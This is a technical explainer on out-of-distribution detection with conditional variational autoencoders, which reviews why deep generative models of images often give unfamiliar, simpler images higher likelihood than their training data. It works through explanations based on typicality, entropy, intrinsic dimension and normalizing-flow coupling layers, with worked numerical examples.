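# Out-of-distribution detection with conditional variational autoencoders that separate the label from the latent code

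## The detection problem and the conditional variational autoencoder

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the distribution that produced the model's training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution). The task matters for classifiers in particular, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input a label from a fixed list. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten labels to a scanned invoice.

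A network's confidence in its label does not reliably show whether an input is out of distribution. In *Deep Verifier Networks*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2021) show that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, labels the shrunken logo of a conference organiser "plane" with high confidence. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with up to 91% confidence.

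A detector is a second component that accepts or rejects each input before anyone acts on the classifier's label. Its use avoids relying on the closed-set assumption, which is that test data come from the same distribution as training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses this name for the assumption and distinguishes several related terms. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on all of them, and novelty detection is the extreme case with a single training class. In anomaly detection, the training data may contain a few abnormal examples. Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection typically takes the unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset. Researchers often use these names interchangeably.

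### OOD inputs, misclassifications and adversarial examples

A classifier can also make mistakes on inputs that are not OOD. A misclassified input comes from the training distribution but gets the wrong label, as when the classifier labels a blurry picture of a cat "dog". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change the prediction, such as a picture that still looks like a cat but that the classifier now labels "truck".

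Che and colleagues describe the difference in terms of probability. An OOD input $x$ is improbable under the training distribution $p(x)$. An adversarial example differs so little from a real image that it may be quite probable under $p(x)$, but the pair of image and predicted label is improbable under the joint distribution $p(x,y)$. The same is true of many misclassifications. A detector that examines only the input therefore has some evidence of a problem with the invoice but very little with the altered cat, whose predicted label doesn't match the image.

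### Rejecting improbable inputs

The idea behind most of what follows dates back to 1994. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop treated novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe his rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. The detector fits a model of the density $p(x)$ to the training data, accepts an input $x$ if $\log p(x) \ge \delta$ for a chosen threshold $\delta$, and rejects it otherwise.

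They say the rule worked in Bishop's test, where the model learned four classes and had to reject data from a fifth. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. They suspect that the success was a coincidence or was partly due to the small number of dimensions, because deep generative models of images often assign higher likelihood to OOD inputs than to in-distribution ones.

Bishop's rule requires a density model. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes a simple method that estimates the density of each class by counting the training examples near the input, and rejects the input if the count is low. Che and colleagues consider such neighbour-based methods usually unreliable for images, which have thousands of pixel values each. A variational autoencoder is one way to estimate a density for data with that many dimensions.

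### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input $x$ into a short vector $z$ called the latent code, and a decoder trained to rebuild $x$ from $z$. A plain autoencoder gives each input a single code and does not constrain how the codes are distributed. The codes can collapse into isolated clusters, and a point from the empty space between clusters decodes to something meaningless (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). A plain autoencoder also does not define a probability for $x$.

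The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, repairs both faults by giving every part a probabilistic reading. The prior $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The decoder $p(x|z)$ turns a code into a distribution over inputs, for instance a mean value for each pixel with some spread around it. Together they define a density for every possible input:

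$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

$p(x)$ is the density that the decoder gives to $x$, averaged over codes drawn from the prior. The integral has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. Estimating it by sampling codes from the prior is inefficient, because the decoder gives $x$ almost no density under nearly all of them.

This is why the model needs an encoder $q(z|x)$. For each input $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate of the code. These define a narrow Gaussian distribution over codes that could plausibly have produced $x$. The encoder approximates the exact posterior $p(z|x) = p(x|z)p(z)/p(x)$, whose denominator $p(x)$ is intractable.

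Training needs a quantity that a computer can evaluate, and a few lines of algebra supply one. Bayes' rule gives $\log p(x) = \log p(x,z) - \log p(z|x)$ for any code $z$. The left side does not depend on $z$, so it stays the same if we average the right side over codes from the encoder. Adding and subtracting $\log q(z|x)$ inside the average gives

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z|x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

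Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. Dropping it can therefore only make the right side smaller. What remains is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and splitting $\log p(x,z)$ into $\log p(x|z) + \log p(z)$ puts it in its usual form:

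$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term of the bound measures reconstruction: how probable the original $x$ is under the decoder's output when the code is drawn from the encoder's distribution for $x$. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed spread, this is the negative squared error, up to scale and a constant. The KL term penalizes codes that stray from the prior. When both distributions are Gaussian, it has an exact formula, $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2)$. A coordinate with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ adds about 0.82 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). A coordinate with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every input adds nothing, but it carries no information about $x$.

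A model with two possible codes, each with prior probability 1/2, illustrates the bound. Suppose the decoder gives $x$ probability 0.8 under code A and 0.2 under code B. Then $p(x) = 0.5$ and $\log p(x) = -0.693$. An encoder that assigns probability 0.5 to each code has an ELBO of $-0.916$. This is 0.223 below $\log p(x)$, and the gap equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If the encoder matches that posterior, the ELBO rises to $-0.693$.

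Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the ELBO over the training set. Kingma and Welling made this practical by writing the random code as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. The randomness then comes from outside the networks, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In their experiments, one random code per input was enough as long as each training step averaged over a batch of about 100 inputs.

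The gap between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$ matters for detection because it varies from input to input, and training reduces it only on data like the training set. Ranking inputs by their ELBO is therefore not quite the same as ranking them by their log-likelihood.

### Adding the label

A conditional VAE gives the decoder a label $y$ along with the code, so that the model describes $p(x|y)$, the density of an input given its class. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, gave the design its name. They wanted to predict complicated outputs, such as the outline of a bird, from an image, so in their notation $x$ is the condition and $y$ the thing generated. With the roles swapped to suit a detector, their bound reads

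$$\log p(x|y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y)}\big[\log p(x|z,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big).$$

The derivation is the same as above, with every term conditioned on $y$. The prior may depend on the label, as it does here, or one can simplify it to the same $p(z)$ for all labels.

The model needs a latent code as well as a label because many outputs can fit the same condition. Sohn and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits into quarters and had models fill in three quarters from the remaining one. A network without a latent code produced a single, often blurry, completion and scored 99.8 on negative conditional log-likelihood, where lower is better. The conditional VAE scored 63.9 and produced varied samples, some of which turned a 3 into a 5. The label "cat" likewise fits many images, so the code has to supply the pose, colour and background.

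In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) had already built a closely related model for a different purpose, learning from mostly unlabelled data. Their model draws a class $y$ and a code $z$ independently and generates $x$ from both. For handwritten digits, $y$ determines which digit appears and $z$ determines the handwriting. Their bound for labelled data is on the joint $\log p(x,y)$, so subtracting $\log p(y)$ gives a bound on $\log p(x|y)$.

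The condition can be the current state of a software agent's environment instead of a class. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) trains conditional VAEs to model the next state given the current one, and flags transitions that the models reconstruct badly.

The independence of $y$ and $z$ in the model of Kingma and colleagues is an assumption about how data arise. It does not guarantee that the codes coming out of a trained encoder are free of label information. The usual measure of that is the mutual information between label and code,

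$$I(y;z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)}\left[\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}\right],$$

which is the divergence between the joint distribution and what it would be if $y$ and $z$ were independent. It equals the amount by which knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about $y$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Take two equally common classes and a code whose sign is its only link to the class. If the sign always matches the class, the mutual information is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If it matches nine times in ten, the figure is 0.37, and at five times in ten it is 0.

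Label information in the code $z$ harms detection because the decoder may then not use $y$. In the extreme case $p(x|z,y) = p(x|z)$, and if all labels share a prior over codes, integrating over $z$ gives the same $p(x)$ for every label. The Deep Verifier Network (DVN) of Che and colleagues adds a training penalty on $I(y;z)$ to prevent this. Its encoder also receives only $x$, because the label at test time may be wrong.

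### Scoring an input under its predicted label

With such a model, the detector can test whether $x$ is a probable example of the label $\hat y$ that the classifier has just predicted, rather than whether $x$ is a probable input, as in Bishop's rule. This conditional rule accepts $x$ if $\log p(x|\hat y) \ge \delta$.

Che and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, a single class varies less than the whole dataset, so its density should be easier to learn. Second, the altered cat with the label "truck" is unremarkable as an image but very improbable given that label. The same score can therefore flag OOD inputs, adversarial examples and misclassifications.

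Bayes' rule shows exactly how much changes:

$$\log p(x|\hat y) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat y|x) - \log p(\hat y),$$

where $p(\hat y|x)$ is the probability that the generative model itself, not the classifier, would give the label. With ten equally common classes the last term adds 2.3 nats to every score. If the generative model agrees fully with the classifier, $\log p(\hat y|x)$ is zero and the conditional score is the old score plus that constant. If it gives the label a chance of one in a million, the score drops by 13.8. So for exact densities the whole benefit of conditioning comes from disagreement between the two models. That is promising for the altered cat. It is less obviously so for the invoice, which may look no less like a truck than like anything else on the list.

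### Measuring a detector

Two measures of detector performance are common, and both treat in-distribution inputs as the positives. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of OOD inputs that it rejects. The first measure, TNR at 95% TPR, is the share of OOD inputs rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The second, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted over all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. AUROC equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. It is 50% for a detector that guesses at random and 100% for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

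Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, five of each kind:

| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | in | in | in | in | OOD | OOD | in | OOD | OOD | OOD |

With only five in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 3, the lowest in-distribution score. The detector then accepts the OOD inputs at 5 and 4 and rejects the other three, which gives a TNR of 60%. AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one in-distribution and one OOD input, in which the in-distribution input scores higher. There are 25 such pairs. The top four in-distribution inputs score higher in all 20 of their pairs and the input at 3 does so in three of its five, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 92%. The in-distribution input at 3 lowers the TNR by 40 points, because the threshold has to accept it,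 and lowers the AUROC by 8.

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, which makes results easier to compare across test sets, but neither measures what share of the rejected inputs are OOD. At 95% TPR, the detector rejects one ordinary input in twenty. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the detector catches every one, then out of 100,000 inputs it rejects 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 ordinary ones.

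## Why generative models give high likelihood to unfamiliar data

Bishop's rule works only if the model assigns low density to unfamiliar data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found the reverse in three quite different kinds of image model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Researchers still disagree about why, and the answer matters in practice because each explanation implies a different fix.

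### The 2018 experiments

One of the models was a VAE. Another was PixelCNN, which generates an image pixel by pixel and predicts each one from those before it. Most of the work used Glow, which is a normalizing flow: an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a noise vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size. Because $f$ is invertible, a flow has an exact log-likelihood where a VAE has only a bound:

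$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Here $p_z$ is a standard Gaussian, and the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and tested it on another with images of the same size. They paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) with MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN). A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

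| Input | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar dataset (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant shade (mid-grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

SVHN images have a higher log-likelihood than held-out CIFAR-10 images by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,289 nats per image. The whole histogram of SVHN scores lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few odd images do not explain the difference. PixelCNN and the VAE produced the same shift on both pairs. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the faces.

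Generative models give high likelihood to unfamiliar images that are simpler than the training images, and a blank image is the extreme case. More complex unfamiliar images get a lower likelihood than the training data. For example, a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, and a Glow trained on MNIST does the same for FashionMNIST. Random pixels get a very low likelihood.

The obvious fixes did not stop Glow from assigning higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. When the researchers split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian term but higher on the determinant term. They therefore retrained Glow with a determinant that was the same for every input, but SVHN still received higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Early stopping would not have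 helped either, because SVHN had higher likelihood throughout training.

### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the variance of the pixel values. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the unfamiliar one, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$. If both have the same mean $x_0$, expanding $\log p$ to second order around $x_0$ gives

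$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

The matrix $\nabla^2\log p(x_0)$ describes the curvature of the log-density, which is negative around a peak. If the unfamiliar data distribution $q$ also has a smaller variance than the training data, the product of the curvature and the variance difference is positive, so the unfamiliar data receive higher likelihood.

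For the constant-determinant Glow, the formula becomes simple enough to evaluate. The pixel variances of CIFAR-10, summed over all positions, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in the three colour channels. For SVHN they are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. Because SVHN has less variance in every channel, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for it whatever weights the network has learned. The same reasoning predicts that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood of any of these datasets, and it did for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

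They call the approximation crude. It assumes equal means, holds only near $x_0$, and, for Glow, treats pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated.

A Gaussian example needs none of these excuses. Let the training data come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and suppose the model has learned that distribution perfectly. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\|x\|^2.$$

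The squared length $\|x\|^2$ of a training point is 3,072 on average, so the average score is $-4{,}359$ nats. If the test data come from a Gaussian with the same mean and a quarter of the variance, the average squared length falls to 768 and the average score rises to $-3{,}207$. This is 1,152 nats above the training average, while the standard deviation of the training scores is only $\sqrt{3072/2}$, or about 39 nats. A detector that rejects low densities would therefore accept almost every test point, and its AUROC would be almost zero.

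If the two distributions swap roles, the unfamiliar data score 4,608 nats lower and detection is trivial. CIFAR-10 and SVHN show the same asymmetry.

### The typical set

The perfect model in this example would practically never generate anything like the test data. Its samples lie about 55.4 ± 0.7 units from the centre, while the test points lie about 27.7 units away. The density is highest at the centre, but the shell around 55.4 units has so much more volume that it holds nearly all of the probability.

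Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that image models behave the same way. The typical set of a distribution is the region where nearly all its samples fall. For a single input, they define it as the set of points with

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. On this account, house numbers occupy a part of image space where the CIFAR-10 model has high density but very little total probability. It fits the fact that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. The FashionMNIST model likewise never generates an all-black image, although no other input they tried had a higher density.

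If the account is right, unfamiliar data should have unusually high or unusually low likelihoods. The 2019 paper checks this by comparing the average log-likelihood of a batch of images with that of the training set. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, compared with about 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 batches. This is good evidence of a shift, but weaker evidence that images resemble the Gaussian example, where a single test point is 29 standard deviations out and is enough to detect the difference. Real photographs vary much more in their likelihood, so the likelihood histograms of the two datasets overlap.

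Sometimes the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar data coincide. A Glow trained on CelebA gives the CIFAR datasets almost the same spread of log-likelihoods as the faces. The same happens when a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST is given NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and the typicality test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. The definition above permits such cases because it depends only on the log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the vector with a 1 in every coordinate has a squared length of exactly 3,072 and therefore the average score. It passes the test for any $\epsilon$, even though a random draw will never have 3,072 equal coordinates.

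More recent evidence suggests that something like this happens in real flows. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) found that continuous flows, which gradually turn an image into noise, map OOD images to noise vectors that are highly atypical under the Gaussian prior in ways that the likelihood doesn't capture. This favours typicality as an explanation, but in a broader sense than the 2019 definition, because a noise vector can be atypical in its pattern rather than its density.

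### Is the model simply wrong?

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also start from the gap between the typical set and the high-density region. They conclude that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) disagree in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attributing the failures to misestimation, a difference between the learned density and the true one.

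They dispute the typical-set account's premise that the relevant OOD data can lie where the true density of the training distribution is high. They assume instead that the training and OOD distributions share no images. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be an SVHN house number, the true density at a house number is zero, and any density the model assigns there is an error.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes both densities positive everywhere. This is correct, but a positive density can still be negligible. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and the nearest photograph differs from a house number by 50 levels at a typical pixel. That difference lowers the log-density at the house number by about 3.8 million nats. Zhang and colleagues therefore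 seem to be right on the narrow point that the CIFAR-10 model overrates house numbers.

"Misestimation" may not explain much, because the error can be tiny by the standard that training uses. In the Gaussian example, we can replace the perfect model with a mixture that gives the test distribution a weight of $e^{-100}$. The average training score falls by about $4\times10^{-44}$ nats, and the model would generate a test-like point about four times in $10^{44}$ draws, so neither a training run nor a person looking at samples could detect the error. Yet the test data now score about 2,029 nats above the training data, up from 1,152.

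In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove that for any bounded density, finite training set and finite list of OOD points, there is another density with exactly the same values on the training points and arbitrarily high values on the OOD points. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one the model learns.

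Two papers from 2025 report that OOD detection can improve when a model fits the training data less well, the opposite of what we would expect if misestimation were the main cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* fits a Gaussian mixture with one component per class to the training data, then moves its covariances step by step towards the identity matrix. It reports that this degrades the model but improves OOD detection at every step. *OOD Detection with immature Models* reports that partly trained flows detect OOD data at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better.

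A one-dimensional case from the first of these papers helps explain the result. The in-distribution data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data have mean 2 and the same variance. The exact density ranks points by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A Gaussian centred far to the left models the training data very poorly, but it ranks points from left to right and reaches 92.1%. The exact density does worse because it also gives low scores to points on the far left, where few OOD points lie.

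The wrong model performs better because it happens to encode where the OOD data are. This amounts to an assumption about which OOD distributions matter, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without one. The reason is that whatever region a detector accepts, some OOD distribution lies entirely inside it.

Another version of the misestimation account is that the problem comes from using a single fitted model. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that many different densities fit the training data about equally well. A single maximum-likelihood fit does not show how much these densities differ elsewhere. However, averaging five Glow models did not reduce the errors, as it should have if they were random, so the networks apparently make the same error each time.

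### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh set the whole question of model error aside. A density is probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on how one measures volume. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the data, then

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. $f$ loses no information, but it can change the ranking of inputs by density.

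An ordinary change of image format can greatly change the relative likelihood of two images. Let $v$ be the physical brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $u = \sqrt v$, which is roughly how image files store it. The density of $u$ is the density of $v$ times $2u$. This factor is 0.4 at a dark pixel with $v = 0.04$ and 1.6 at a bright one with $v = 0.64$. If one image consists of 3,072 such dark values and another of 3,072 such bright values, switching from $v$ to $u$ raises the log-density of the bright image by 4,259 nats relative to the dark one, nearly twice the log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

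They prove that for any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive constant, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at $x$'s new location equals $s(x)$. The construction changes only the last coordinate, replacing it with the integral of $p/s$ along that coordinate, where $p$ is the original density. The derivative of the new coordinate is $p/s$, so the change of coordinates divides $p$ by $p/s$, which leaves $s$. A second theorem covers models that map data to a fixed distribution such as a standard Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of any two points while keeping the overall distribution exactly the same. Knowing that the codes are Gaussian therefore does not determine which inputs get high density.

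Their own example uses coloured pixels. Black pixels fill a cube of volume 1,000 in colour space, and white pixels fill a cube of volume 1. There is one white pixel for every thousand black ones, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. (The text gives the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities it reports require $1/1001$.) A third, very rare group of dark grey pixels has density 0.0001. Anyone looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold would flag only the dark grey ones, even if the density were known exactly.

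The argument assumes that, given unlimited data and model capacity, whether something counts as an anomaly should not depend on an invertible change of representation. A defender of likelihood can reasonably reject this and hold that some coordinates are better than others. The choice of coordinates then becomes an assumption that needs justification, and few papers justify using pixels.

This argument only partly explains the 2018 results. It shows why models were never guaranteed to give unfamiliar data lower likelihood, but not why the simpler dataset so regularly gets the higher likelihood in pixel coordinates.

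### Entropy and intrinsic dimension

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, address that regularity with a standard identity. The average log-likelihood that a model $p$ gives to data from $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - H(q).$$

The divergence measures how badly the model fits the data, which is what a detector needs. The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data. Varied data have high entropy, which lowers their average log-likelihood under every model, including a perfect one.

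In the Gaussian example, both terms can be computed exactly. The mismatch between the test data and the model lowers the test data's average log-likelihood by 977 nats. Their entropy is 2,230 nats, compared with 4,359 for the training data, which raises their average log-likelihood by 2,129 nats relative to the training data. The net result is the same 1,152-nat advantage found earlier.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, but the 2018 figures are enough for a rough version of the same calculation on images. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out SVHN images. Suppose each Glow fits its own dataset almost perfectly, so that the entropies are about 2.057 for SVHN and 3.464 for CIFAR-10. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the bad fit adds 0.332 to SVHN's score, but its lower entropy subtracts 1.407, so SVHN scores 1.075 better than CIFAR-10. The model does fit SVHN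 badly, since 0.332 bits per dimension is about 707 nats per image. The estimate depends on the assumption that each Glow fits its own dataset well, which Zhang and colleagues dispute.

The identity concerns averages over a dataset, but a detector has to classify single inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a single OOD input scores higher than an in-distribution one. Suppose the score of a random OOD input minus the score of a random in-distribution input has mean $\mu > 0$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then the OOD input scores higher with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. For the Gaussian example, this bound is 99.88%.

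They also concede that poor fit may be part of the problem. If the two datasets had no images in common and the model were perfect, the divergence would be infinite and the OOD likelihood would be zero, which nobody observes.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, adds noise to each input before the flow scores it, with more noise the less the input resembles a stored bank of in-distribution examples. This raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs most, and he derives lower bounds on how far it should shift the likelihoods in favour of in-distribution data. On standard benchmarks, the procedure corrected the ordering, so that in-distribution data received the higher likelihoods. This result agrees with the entropy account, but it is weaker evidence about flows than it may seem, because the correction persists even when the flow receives only meaningless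 noise in place of the image. The comparison with the stored bank must therefore be supplying the information about familiarity.

Entropy describes a whole distribution, but *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) gives a similar explanation that applies to a single point. It uses local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which one can move from a point and still find data the model could produce. A simple image has few such directions. In all other directions, the model's probability is confined to a very thin layer, so the density there is enormous even if the layer contains very little probability.

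Suppose a model gives a probability of $e^{-100}$ to a region that is 0.1 units wide in 1,000 directions and 1 unit wide in the rest. The region's volume is $10^{-1000}$, so the log-density inside is $2{,}303 - 100 = 2{,}203$ nats. A region 1 unit wide in every direction that holds nearly all the probability has a log-density of about 0. The thin region therefore has a log-density about 2,203 nats higher, even though the model almost never samples from it.

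In their experiments, a detector that thresholds both likelihood and intrinsic dimension clearly beat one that thresholds likelihood alone, which they take as strong support for the explanation. However, the estimator they used for diffusion models gives very different values on image datasets from older estimators. They suspect the method still works because detection depends only on how the inputs are ranked. If so, any measure that ranks images by simplicity might work, and the experiment cannot easily distinguish the intrinsic-dimension explanation from the entropy one.

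### What flows learn from pixels

None of this says why networks trained on such different photographs all end up favouring the same simple images. Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows. Glow and a related model, RealNVP, consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input in two, leaves the part $x_{\text{id}}$ unchanged and uses it to transform the other part:

$$x_{\text{change}} \leftarrow \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\cdot\exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

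The networks $s$ and $t$ set the scale and the shift. The log-determinant is the sum of the scales, so training favors large values of $s$. But a large scale also lengthens the noise vector, which lowers the Gaussian term unless $-t(x_{\text{id}})$ is close to $x_{\text{change}}$. A coupling layer therefore increases the likelihood by predicting hidden pixels from visible ones.

In a checkerboard split, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and copying them is a good prediction for almost any image. A RealNVP trained only on images of clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well. Its scale factors were largest in areas of uniform colour, which explains why blank backgrounds receive such high likelihoods.

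The researchers then split the image into a top and a bottom half, so that the layers could no longer predict pixels from their neighbours. The first layer predicted badly, as expected, but the later layers predicted almost perfectly, even for digits, which should be impossible for a network trained only on clothing. They could do this because the first layer writes information about the top half into the bottom half, and the next layer reads it back.

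To block both routes, they put a narrow bottleneck in the prediction networks. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 dimensions, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave the clothing much higher likelihood than the digits, and its likelihood on clothing stayed about the same. The bottleneck helped only partly on faces, where SVHN still received slightly higher likelihood than CelebA. Flows can also separate two datasets well if training raises the likelihood of one and lowers that of the other, so they have capacity that ordinary training does not use.

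This is the most concrete of the explanations, and the paper's interventions change the result in the predicted direction. The explanation is limited, though, because PixelCNN and VAEs show the same reversal and have no coupling layers. PixelCNN also predicts pixels from nearby pixels, so a similar explanation is plausible there, but the paper does not test it.

If local pixel structure causes the effect, the effect should fade when the input has no such structure. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, instead of on pixels. Flows trained on the features of SVHN or CelebA detected the other datasets with an AUROC close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC was 73%, which is mediocre, but the ranking was no longer reversed. These features have 1,792 dimensions,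 compared with 3,072 for the pixels, so high dimension alone cannot be the cause. Flows trained on tables of ordinary measurements also ranked the data correctly. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines this pattern.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, reach a similar conclusion with a newer kind of model. They used a diffusion model to compute likelihoods on the features of pre-trained encoders and matched the best current detectors. They conclude that likelihood fails because of properties of image space, not because it is inherently flawed. A sceptic could answer that the encoder had already solved the harder part of the problem by learning from its training data which differences between images matter. Le Lan and Dinh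 would probably call that prior knowledge and say that detection always required it.

The work of 2025 and 2026 therefore tends to explain the problem by what pixel densities measure, and to doubt that better-fitted image models would solve it. It does not single out one explanation, since those based on entropy, intrinsic dimension and local predictability all imply that simple images take little information to describe, and experiments so far rarely distinguish between them.

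### What carries over to variational autoencoders

Most of these arguments apply to any density, including a VAE's. The coupling-layer mechanism does not apply to VAEs, but the usual Gaussian decoder has a bias in the same direction. Its reconstruction term is a squared error, and a short code cannot encode fine texture, so the error is larger for textured images than for smooth ones, whether or not they resemble the training data.

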